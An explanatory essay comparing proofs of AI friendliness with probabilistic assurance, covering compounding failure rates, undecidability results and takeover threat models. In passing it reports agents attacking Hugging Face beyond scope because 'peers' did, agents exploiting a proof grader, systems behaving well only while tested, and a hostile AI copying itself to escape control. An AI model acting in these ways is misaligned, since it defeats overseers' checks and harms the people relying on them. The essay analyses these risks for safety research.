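# Probabilistic Assurance as an Alternative to Guarantees of AI Friendliness

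## What a proof of friendliness and a probabilistic assurance would each claim

A friendly AI system is one whose aims and conduct remain compatible with the interests of the people it affects. A hostile system has a lasting disposition to act against those interests, so an isolated error, even a serious one, does not make a system hostile. Nobody can currently prove that an advanced AI system is friendly. People who ask for assurance may want a guarantee, which is a proof that a stated kind of failure cannot occur under stated assumptions. Or they may want a probabilistic assurance, which is a justified claim, with stated confidence, that the chance of a stated failure is below a stated bound. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors already work with probabilistic assurances.

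### Where the hope for proof came from

According to LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI", and researchers replaced it with "AI alignment" from around 2015. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term to mean "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition covers outward behaviour and leaves the internal mechanism open. Most of the document is about how to build an AI that wants to learn what friendliness is and can recover from its programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky regarded such mistakes as nearly certain.

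Proof plays almost no part in *Creating Friendly AI*. Its glossary contains a "Law of Pragmatism", under which any form of cognition with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. Yudkowsky imagines a perfect Friendly AI that "creates zero risk", but only as an ideal to hold in mind before considering trade-offs. He addresses what happens if something goes wrong despite every precaution by saying that "nothing in this world is perfectly safe" and that the task is to minimise risk.

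Interest in proof grew out of the problem of self-modification, because an AI that rewrites its own code has to keep its goals intact through every rewrite, possibly very many of them. In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser collected Yudkowsky's uses of the word "provably" to correct the impression that the institute was promising certainty. The clearest passage, which Muehlhauser added a year later, dates from September 2005. In it, Yudkowsky pointed to computer processors, for which people choose the intermediate steps and machines verify the resulting proof of correctness, and hoped that an AI could do the same for changes to itself. He valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not value it for its certainty, since the axioms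 might be inconsistent.

Researchers at MIRI then tried to make the idea precise. A 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, modelled agents that approve building successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, with the pattern repeating in each generation. Löb's theorem was an obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true. An agent that must prove its successor's actions are good therefore gets stuck when the successor relies on proofs in the same system. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the problem in *Understanding Trust*, using agents that maximise expected utility. These agents reason with probabilities, and the obstacle does not apply to them.

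Muehlhauser's argument starts from cryptography, where "provably secure" has been a selling point since Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979. Rabin showed that anyone able to break the scheme could also factor a large number, a task that mathematicians assume to be hard but have never proved hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that breaking the scheme is much easier for an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, a case Rabin's formal requirement had not covered. Other attacks have exploited error messages, or the electrical power that a computer draws while it decrypts. Proofs can also contain mistakes. A digital-signature scheme of 2007 came with a four-page security proof that contained an error, and two years later another team showed how to break the scheme.

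MIRI used these cases to identify two limits on any claim of provable friendliness. Nobody can be certain that the formal specification captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning contains no error. The first limit probably matters more for friendliness than for encryption, because writing the specification takes a good deal of philosophy. A proof still gives designers more confidence than they could otherwise have, and it need not cover the whole system. They might verify only the top layer of control. The post's slogan is that a system with a proof "might work" and a system without one "definitely won't work". Muehlhauser's cases support the first claim, but he gives no argument for the second.

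Hope for proof revived in 2023, when *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that researchers had resigned themselves too early to treating AI systems as black boxes. Once researchers can see inside a network, it argued, they can distil its contents into a formal representation and reason about that. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document for the British research funder ARIA, suggested that combining scientific world-models with mathematical proofs may be the answer. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objected to such proposals on the grounds that forecasts about real-world systems are always estimates, not guarantees. Its argument leaves room for rough estimates of an AI system's failure rate but rejects any promise that the rate will be zero.

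Yudkowsky does not now ask for a proof. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* begins with "No" and approves of society taking justified risks. They object to building superintelligence because they think the danger under present methods is extreme, far larger than a small residual chance. On that view, a safety claim can be a probability, but the probability of safety under present methods would be far too low.

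### Two claims about the same system

Suppose a model runs as many copies, all with the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model behaves. A failure occurs when a copy sends its weights to a computer that is not on its operator's authorised list. A guarantee might then read as follows.

> Whatever input it receives, no copy of this model will ever send its weights to an unauthorised computer, provided that the hardware executes every instruction as its formal model describes, the formal specification covers every route by which weights could leave the authorised computers, and the proof checker is sound.

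A probabilistic assurance for the same model and the same failure would look different.

> With 95% confidence, the chance that a given copy sends its weights to an unauthorised computer during one year of running is below 1 in 100,000. This assumes that next year's users bring the same mix of tasks as the users in the trial, that nobody alters the weights, and that the trial's monitors would have caught any transfer.

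Both examples and their figures are invented. Each rules out or bounds one kind of failure, so neither is a claim that the model is friendly. An assessor concerned with friendliness as a whole would also need to say which other failures matter.

The guarantee has no limit on time or use. The assurance covers a fixed amount of exposure, which is the amount of use over which failure could occur. Exposure can be counted in copies, hours, tasks or queries, and the unit here is one copy running for one year. A single unauthorised transfer would refute the guarantee or show that one of its assumptions was false. Several transfers could be consistent with the assurance, since a million copies that each ran for a year at a risk just under the bound would produce about ten on average.

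Both claims depend on assumptions. The guarantee's first assumption, about hardware, can fail, as the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies shows with the example of a "rowhammer" attack. In this attack, a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell until electromagnetic interference alters the protected cell as well. A proof based on the circuit diagram could show that no program can write to that cell, yet the attack would still change it. The assurance is vulnerable in other ways. If next year's users bring harder or stranger tasks, the trial may provide little evidence about how the AI will handle them.

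The guarantee includes no confidence figure because its conclusion is certain if its assumptions hold. Anyone deciding whether to run the model must still judge how likely those assumptions are to hold. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, described this mismatch in ordinary safety-critical software. Formal verification yields absolute claims, and it is not obvious how these can support the claims people want to make about a whole system, which are usually stated as a number of failures of a given severity over its lifetime.

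### Chance in the world and uncertainty about the world

In the specimen assurance, 1 in 100,000 and 95% measure different kinds of uncertainty. Rushby explains the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows the exact probability of heads cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and further study of the coin does not remove it. But real coins may be biased, so a person may also be unsure what the probability of heads is. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, and evidence reduces it.

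If a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, its true probability of heads could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.8. If it lands heads in 6,000 of 10,000 tosses, the true probability is very likely within one percentage point of 0.6. The larger sample removes almost all the epistemic uncertainty, but the next toss still has about a 40% chance of landing tails.

In the assurance, "below 1 in 100,000" describes the chance that a copy fails, and "95% confidence" describes how sure the assessor is of that bound. More testing can raise the confidence or justify a tighter bound, but making the copy safer requires changing the model or the way people use it. Rushby treats probabilities like the 95% as degrees of belief held by the person or organisation responsible for judging whether the system is acceptable.

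Software does not wear out as a turbine blade does, but Rushby explains that its failures are still a matter of chance. A software fault causes a failure every time circumstances activate it, and those circumstances occur with some probability. Some faults cause failures on almost any input, while others do so only on a rare combination. A failure rate, the chance of failure per unit of exposure, reflects how often the inputs that trigger the fault occur.

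The distinction matters when a coin is tossed more than once. If half the coins in a bag have two heads and half have two tails, and you draw one without looking, the chance that the first toss lands heads is one half, just as with a fair coin. But the uncertainty about the drawn coin is entirely epistemic, and a single toss settles it. Ten tosses of a fair coin give at least one head 99.9% of the time, while ten tosses of the drawn coin do so only half the time, because they all land the same way.

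### From one system to many

So far the claims concern one copy. Let p be the chance that a system fails over some stated exposure. It gets through without failing with probability 1 − p. If there are n such systems and their failures are independent, meaning that one failure tells us nothing about whether another will occur, then they all get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

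1 − (1 − p)^n.

When np is small, this comes to about np. If ten systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is very nearly 1 in 100. The approximation breaks down as np approaches 1, since a probability cannot exceed 1, but np is still the expected number of failures.

Claims that sound reassuring can look weak when the formula is applied to them. Suppose a developer calls its systems "99.9% safe". The phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies the failure and the exposure, so assume it means that each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the specified failure in a year.

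| Number of systems | Average number of failures in the year | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

With 1,000 systems, at least one failure is more likely than not, and with 10,000 it is almost certain, even though each system is as safe as before.

A small risk of failure accumulates over repeated uses of one machine, just as it does across many machines. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* observes that an estimate that a DNA synthesiser will produce a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. If that 1% applies independently to each order, then after 69 orders it is more likely than not that at least one product was dangerous.

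Proof attracted Yudkowsky in 2005 because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If an AI rewrote itself 1,000 times, with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging its goals each time, the probability that it would damage them at least once is 63%. The steps of a proof in a sound formal system do not accumulate risk this way, but a wrong specification would still undermine every rewrite at once.

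For a population of AI systems, the relevant measure is population risk, the chance that at least one system fails in the stated way over a stated period. This measure is strict, and it suits failures that could be disastrous even if only one system failed. One of the cautious assumptions Yudkowsky listed for designers is that a single unfriendly AI, "possibly among millions", could severely damage humanity.

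Suppose a developer runs a million copies of one model for a year each, and the responsible body wants the chance of any catastrophic failure among them to be at most 1 in 100. These figures are illustrative. The simple formula gives a first sense of scale, although it assumes that copies fail independently, which is a poor fit for copies of one model because they share any flaw in the weights. If each copy had a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophic failure, the developer should expect about 1,000 such failures. At the specimen assurance's bound of 1 in 100,000 per copy per year, it should still expect about ten.

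## Testing the step from "no proof" to "some systems will be hostile"

The calculations above started from a stated chance of failure. A more ambitious argument starts only from the absence of a proof of friendliness and leads in four steps to the conclusion that a large enough population of systems must contain hostile ones.

1. Nobody has proved that any advanced AI system is friendly.
2. So any given system might be hostile.
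3. So each system has a positive chance of being hostile.
4. So, if people build enough systems, some of them will be hostile.

Step 1 is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows why. Nobody has proved it, so for all anyone can prove, any large even number might be an exception. If the argument above were valid, each such number would have a positive chance of being an exception, and since there are infinitely many of them, some would have to be exceptions. The lack of a proof would then be enough to disprove the conjecture, which it is not.

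### From a gap in knowledge to a chance in the world

Step 2 is harmless if "might" means only that no proof rules out hostility. It then describes a gap in knowledge, which is not evidence of hostility. Debates about AI safety sometimes blur this point because people also disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, place the burden of proof on those who hold that a system is safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, since alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do. These are sensible rules for deciding what to permit. Under such a rule, a drug regulator withholds approval from an untested drug without concluding that it is poisonous.

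Step 3 infers a real-world chance of hostility from a gap in knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 99% sure a training method always produces friendly systems and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that it always produces hostile ones. To the assessor, any one system has a 1% chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one of a thousand systems is hostile is also 1%, because either all of them are or none is, as with repeated tosses of the coin drawn from the mixed bag. If each system instead had an independent 1% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile system in a thousand would be 99.996%. Step 4 needs independent chances, which the lack of a proof does not establish.

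### Positive chances that never add up

Separate positive chances are still not enough. Suppose the i-th system that anyone builds has a chance of 0.01/2^i of being hostile. The first system's chance is 0.5%, the second's is 0.25% and the third's is 0.125%. Every system has a positive chance, so step 3 is true. The sum of all the chances is

0.005 + 0.0025 + 0.00125 + … = 0.01.

The chance that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. So the chance of a hostile system stays below 1% however many systems people build, and step 4 does not follow.

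A defender of step 4 could rescue it by adding a floor, a fixed number above zero that no system's chance of being hostile falls below. If there are also enough systems, and their chances are sufficiently independent, the compounding formula gives a chance of at least one hostile system that approaches 100%. A slightly weaker premise would also work, in which the chances fall towards zero but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, as when the i-th system's chance is 0.01/i. The table compares illustrative patterns for independent systems.

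| Chance that the i-th system is hostile | Chance of at least one hostile system in the first million | The same chance as the number of systems grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, always | 63% | Approaches 100% |
| 1 in a billion, always | 0.1% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.01/i | 13% | Approaches 100% |
| 0.01/2^i | Just under 1% | Stays just under 1% |

The last column can mislead, because "enough" systems may be more than anyone will ever build. With a floor of 1 in a billion on each system's chance of being hostile, it takes about 690 million independent systems to reach an even chance of at least one hostile system. If the chance for the i-th system is 0.01/i, it takes about 10^30.

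A million copies of one model have the same weights, so any positive chance of hostility does not shrink from one copy to the next and serves as a floor. But the shared weights also make the copies far from independent. Separately developed designs are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them, and their developers can learn from earlier failures.

Systems that run together can also influence one another, and a formula that assumes independence does not describe systems that do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the group should continue anyway, because "task impossible, peers doing it".

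### What would make a floor plausible

A floor is plausible if some cause of hostility persists no matter how much designers learn. Deliberate misuse is the clearest candidate. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some systems may be malevolent by design, and better safety methods do not stop a builder who declines to use them. People can also alter systems that began as friendly. Großmann cites research finding that safety training is relatively easy to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some floor therefore seems likely across all the systems that anyone builds or modifies. Such misuse gives much less reason to expect a floor for one developer's unmodified systems running on its own computers.

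Competition could have a similar effect. Großmann also cites work suggesting that competitive and evolutionary pressures favour behaviour that helps a system persist or perform, at the expense of alignment. Training could too, because a model has to generalise from a finite set of examples to situations its developers never covered. Evidence could support or undermine each of these causal claims, and none of them depends on whether anybody has a proof of friendliness.

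*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, argues against assuming a minimum probability of catastrophe. It criticises the habit of inferring from past disasters that a vastly larger one must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. Some probabilities are tiny. Twenty coin tosses all land heads less than once in a million attempts, and forty do so less than once in a trillion. But these probabilities are so small because the tosses are independent, and AI systems may not be. The essay also holds that probabilities in large systems tend towards either 0 or 1, which gives no reason to expect 0 in the case of AI.

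The essay attributes to Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, and others the reply that very low estimates are suspect because, however large the system, thinking about it happens on a small scale. This is a fair warning against extreme confidence. But the possibility that an assessor's reasoning is wrong is one doubt shared by every system judged that way. It does not add a new chance of hostility with each new system, so it cannot serve as the floor in step 4.

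### What the impossibility results rule out

Mathematical impossibility results are too narrow to show that nobody can ever verify friendliness and that some risk must therefore always remain.

The impossibility results are based on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applied this to harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a given program with a given input would harm humans. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops. The harm-checking procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

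Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the idea. It says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which starts with a program that has the property and adds an arbitrary computation that must run first. The combined program behaves like the original only if that computation stops, so a procedure that could detect the property could also detect whether the computation stops.

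Both proofs concern a procedure that has to be right about every program. They don't rule out proofs about particular programs, or bounds on how often a particular program fails. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator on any given input. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, also accepts this limit on the proofs. Another version of his paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

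Designers can also avoid the hard cases by choosing what they build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, but point out that a finite set of provably aligned operations can generate an endless list of provably aligned AIs. They conclude that alignment should come from the architecture, and that designers should require every system to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. It is less clear whether systems built this way could match the abilities of current models.

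Alfonseca and colleagues use an example, the "busy beaver", that now counts against the pessimistic reading. A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general algorithm can recognise busy beavers, and in 2016 nobody knew the answer for machines with five states. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is still undecidable.

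Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection about restricted cases. They reply that superintelligent machines would use Turing-complete programming languages, which can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as input. The point about languages applies equally to calculators, which people also write in such languages. The point about inputs is more serious, because a system that must respond to whatever the world presents is far harder to analyse than a calculator. Even so, they grant that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident in them "for all practical purposes". They doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence, but they say that computability theory cannot settle this. The theory limits the use of one AI to guarantee that the catastrophic risk from another is zero, which is a different claim from a justified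 bound on a small risk.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own argument would rule out even verdicts about particular highly intelligent systems. They argue that an intelligent agent cannot predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it first has to weigh the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict whether the agent would act harmfully, the agent could apply it to itself and cut its deliberation short. They conclude that no such procedure exists. But a procedure that gave only a probability would not give the agent certainty. They also treat a prediction about one feature of the outcome as if it replaced the whole deliberation, whereas a host who is sure of not poisoning the guests still has to decide what to cook.

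### Limits on checking real networks

Undecidability has little direct bearing on today's language models. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision are not strictly Turing-complete. The relevant obstacle for these models is the amount of computation required. Checking even simple properties of a standard neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

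Agarwal calls a checking procedure sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three properties over an unlimited range of inputs, although it can have any two. An assessor might, for example, keep soundness and tractability by certifying behaviour only on a limited range of inputs.

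Agarwal argues in part that a tractable procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, while two systems can agree on all of these and differ elsewhere. This is true of procedures that only observe behaviour, but a procedure that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as Agarwal's own experiment shows. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs, then used interval bound propagation to pass whole ranges of inputs through it layer by layer. This certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive on the largest ones. The network is too small to tell us much about how far such methods will scale.

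Agarwal also describes a form of probabilistic assurance that becomes possible without perfect soundness. From a finite number of tests, an assessor could bound the chance of certifying a misaligned system by some small number ε. But tests score a system against a stand-in for what people want, and nobody has a true measure of alignment with which to calibrate ε. Agarwal calls the overall result "not a counsel of despair" and recommends that developers state which guarantee they have given up and what remains.

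*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarizes two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference. One argues that aligning an AI with all human values is intractable. The other derives explicit bounds on the probability of failure for a much narrower target, corrigibility, which is roughly a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. These bounds allow for errors in the system's learning and planning.

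### Whether the barriers survive a tolerance for error

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that the barriers remain even when some error is acceptable. If that were right, they would be a problem for probabilistic assurance too.

Yao's main complexity result concerns policies, which are rules that map each input to an action. Given any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, Yao builds a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when every input makes the formula true. Deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete, which again means that no known method is fast in every case.

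If the formula is sometimes false, the policy fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so Yao's proof covers only error tolerances below 1/2^m. With m = 100, that limit is about 1 in 10^30. A tolerance below 1/2^m does not allow a single failing input, so it amounts to requiring zero error.

Yao nevertheless claims that the tolerances required in aviation or medicine, such as 1 in a billion, fall within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does not imply this. One in a billion is below 1/2^m only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can try all of the roughly 540 million inputs that 29 variables allow. For more complex systems, this tolerance is outside the region that the proof covers. It may still be hard to compute exactly whether a system meets a tolerance looser than 1/2^m. But random sampling can distinguish a policy that fails on far fewer than one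 input in a billion from one that fails on far more, and the number of samples needed does not grow with m.

Yao has a better argument for caution about sampling. A capable system with bad aims may search for the rare inputs that let it cause harm, or behave well only while people are testing it. In either case, test results would be a poor guide to how it behaves in later use. An assessor has to take this possibility seriously, but it concerns how a particular system behaves, and the coNP-completeness result adds no support for it.

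Another of Yao's theorems holds that the safe policies have measure zero, so randomly chosen parameters would have no chance of producing one. To extend such results from zero error to any positive tolerance, Yao treats the set of policies that meet a loose standard as part of the set that meets a stricter one. This is backwards, because every policy that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one. The looser set can therefore have positive measure even when the stricter set has measure zero. Yao's own simulation contradicts the extended claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01. If the set of such policies had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero.

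The original measure-zero proof also fails. It relies on a safety margin that changes continuously with the network's parameters. If a network's margin is above the required level, small enough changes to its parameters keep it above that level, so the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume.

Yao also offers a theorem that would supply the missing lower limit on the expected risk of any learned policy. The proof assumes that every policy outside the perfectly safe set has at least some minimum risk. This assumption is itself a lower limit on risk, and Yao gives no independent reason to accept it.

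Part of Yao's concern does not depend on a theorem. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a second, and each has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, Yao calculates that it will cause one about every 11.6 days, or about 31 a year. The calculation is correct, but it assumes the failure rate per decision, so the conclusion depends on whether that rate is justified.

### Arguments that rest on the size of the risk

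Großmann makes the most direct case that near-perfect alignment may not be enough. He accepts that the hardness results concern worst cases and that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. But he argues that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses, that a system that copies itself could spread a single failure to many copies, and that competition could make systems worse over time.

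Repeated use means that the acceptable failure rate must fall as exposure grows, but not that every achievable rate is too high. Self-copying and change over time are bigger problems for an assessor, because a rate measured today may not hold for next year's population. Neither makes failure certain, but both mean that an assessor must keep checking the rate after first bounding it.

Großmann also argues that a population of AI systems can cause harm even if none of them is hostile. He cites experiments in which organisations of several AI agents, built from models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles, pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that the experiments do not show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the absence of hostile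 systems rules out serious harm.

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but that nobody has shown that highly capable AI can be controlled. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. For the hardest case, he concludes that the best achievable result is "Safer AI", not "100% Safe AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

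That conclusion combines a claim about what is possible with a judgement about how much risk of extinction people should accept. Even if perfect control is impossible, the remaining risk could be large or extremely small. Yampolskiy's standard rules out both, but that judgement does not imply that any system will be hostile. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against declaring friendly AI impossible too soon, since that amounts to a claim about every possible design for a mind.

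Yudkowsky and Soares argue differently and do not ask for a proof. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that a proof about a superintelligence is possible even in principle, and say that even if it were, it would probably not be worth pursuing. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one that merely has faulty seatbelts. In their view, disaster is the default outcome when developers grow a superintelligence whose drives are only loosely related to what its operators intended.

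Their argument does not need steps 1 to 4. If the first superintelligence had, say, a 90% chance of being hostile, that would be alarming without a floor or a large population. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the lack of proof would give them almost no case for stopping. Their conclusion depends on a high estimate of p, the chance that a given superintelligence is hostile. They estimate p as high because they think current methods give developers too little control over the drives that training produces. Someone who disagrees has to show that developers have more control than that, or that loosely related drives are less dangerous.

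## Deciding what counts as failure and how many failures are survivable

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the chance of one kind of failure, a superintelligence that turns out hostile. An assessor must first say which events count as failures, because the rate at which a system writes wrong dates in summaries can be very different from the rate at which it causes a permanent loss of human control.

An error is a wrong result from a system working on its assigned task, such as an invoice with the wrong total. An unauthorised act is something the operator forbade or never permitted, such as copying customer records to an outside server to finish a job sooner. Such an act counts as a failure even if no harm follows. A lasting hostile disposition is a state of the system rather than an event, and it may exist for months before the system does anything visible. An irreversible catastrophe is an outcome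 from which people cannot recover, such as the permanent loss of control over their own future.

Suppose that each of the million copies in the running example carries out 10,000 tasks in its year. The rates below are invented.

| Kind of failure | Illustrative rate | Average number among a million copies in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 in 100 tasks | 100 million |
| Unauthorised act | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 100,000 |
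| Lasting hostile disposition | 1 in a million per copy per year | 1 |
| Irreversible catastrophe | 1 in a billion per copy per year | 0.001 |

The developer of this model could truthfully advertise a failure rate of one in a hundred or one in a billion, depending on what counts as failure, so a customer who heard only the number would learn almost nothing. An assessor also cannot work out one rate from another, because better training might cut errors tenfold without changing the chance of a hostile disposition.

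If hostile copies were the only source of catastrophes, the table would imply that one hostile copy in a thousand causes a catastrophe. But there may be other sources. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in networks of interacting agents. A hostile system, on the other hand, may never get the opportunity to do harm.

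Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People could reasonably have called it aligned by the standards of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect. Negligence law judges an action by what people could have known when they took it, and Großmann similarly wants assessors to decide in advance what counts as misalignment. He notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. Such acts, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to count, but the count supports a claim about catastrophe only if the assessor can also estimate how often these acts lead to one.

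### A threshold for irreversible harm

No developer could keep the population risk of errors low. Even for hostile dispositions, a measure that counts any single failure may be stricter than necessary, because people might catch one hostile copy and shut it down before it does lasting damage. A threshold model allows for this by assuming that harm becomes irreversible only if at least k systems are hostile together, and that people can repair the damage done by fewer.

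Let p be the chance that a copy turns hostile during the year, and set it at one in a million. Among a million copies, the average number that turn hostile is then one. If they do so independently, the number follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. With an average of m, the chance of exactly j hostile copies is

e^(−m) × m^j / j!

With m = 1, the chance of at least one hostile copy is 63%, the same as the compounding formula gave. The chance of five or more is 0.4%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. The middle column of the table gives these results, and the columns beside it show what happens if p is ten times lower or higher.

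| Hostile copies needed for irreversible harm (k) | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | About 1 in 13 million | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 | Below 1 in 10^16 | About 1 in 10 million | 54% |

A high threshold k gives a lot of protection while the average number of hostile copies is well below k, but very little once the average reaches k. At k = 5, an assessor who underestimates p by a factor of ten could report a risk of 0.4% when the true figure is 97%. An error of that size would not be surprising for an event that nobody has observed. These figures also assume that copies fail independently, and a shared flaw that turned every copy hostile at once would exceed any threshold.

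"Together" also needs a definition, because k has no fixed meaning without a statement of how long a hostile system can stay active. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, so that about ten copies turn hostile over the year, and operators find each one and switch it off a week after it turns. The chance that five are ever active at the same time is then roughly 1 in 2,000. If operators found none of them before the year ended, the chance would be 97%.

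### Whether one hostile system is enough

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the standard argument that k may be one. A system has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to dominate the world completely. An AI might gain such a lead before any rival caught up if each improvement to itself made the next one easier. Yudkowsky and Soares put the same view into the title of their book. Soares told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is the death of everyone on the planet. The number of well-behaved systems that already exist doesn't affect this argument unless they are about as capable as the hostile one.

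The same conclusion follows from a weaker premise. Software is easy to duplicate, so a single hostile system could become many if it escaped its operators' control and found enough computers to run on. Even if k were a thousand, one system able to make a thousand working copies of itself would be enough.

The case for a large k starts from human society, which survives a great many criminals because most people don't join them and no criminal is much more capable than the police. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values than about whether those machines live under common laws. A machine that trades and owns property under a legal system has its own reasons to keep that system working. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that highly capable AI could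 consist of many separate services with limited tasks. He later proposed having systems with different training and information check one another, because a conspiracy would then require many dissimilar systems to cooperate.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, makes a less theoretical case in a debate with Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He expects security failures to fall well short of extinction and to give people repeated chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop development. Shapira replied that he could not see who at the AI companies could press the stop button. Korman answered that another company might raise the alarm and that the government could bomb the data centre as a last resort. He also pointed out that history is full of disasters that could have happened and did not. But that record covers only opponents no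 more intelligent than humans, so it provides little evidence about the systems that worry Soares. Korman's better point is that k can stay high for a long time if the small failures come first and people act on them, though his argument depends on both conditions.

There is some early evidence on how far friendly systems would restrain hostile ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a swarm of maths agents at Google DeepMind, some of which found an exploit that got proofs past an automated grader. Of the agents, 9% ignored their instructions, for example by using the exploit, and another 5% hesitated before joining them. A further 24% refused to cheat and took steps such as reporting their peers, broadcasting warnings or proposing patches. The remaining 62% never knew about the exploit because the cheating agents worked through the open problems so fast.

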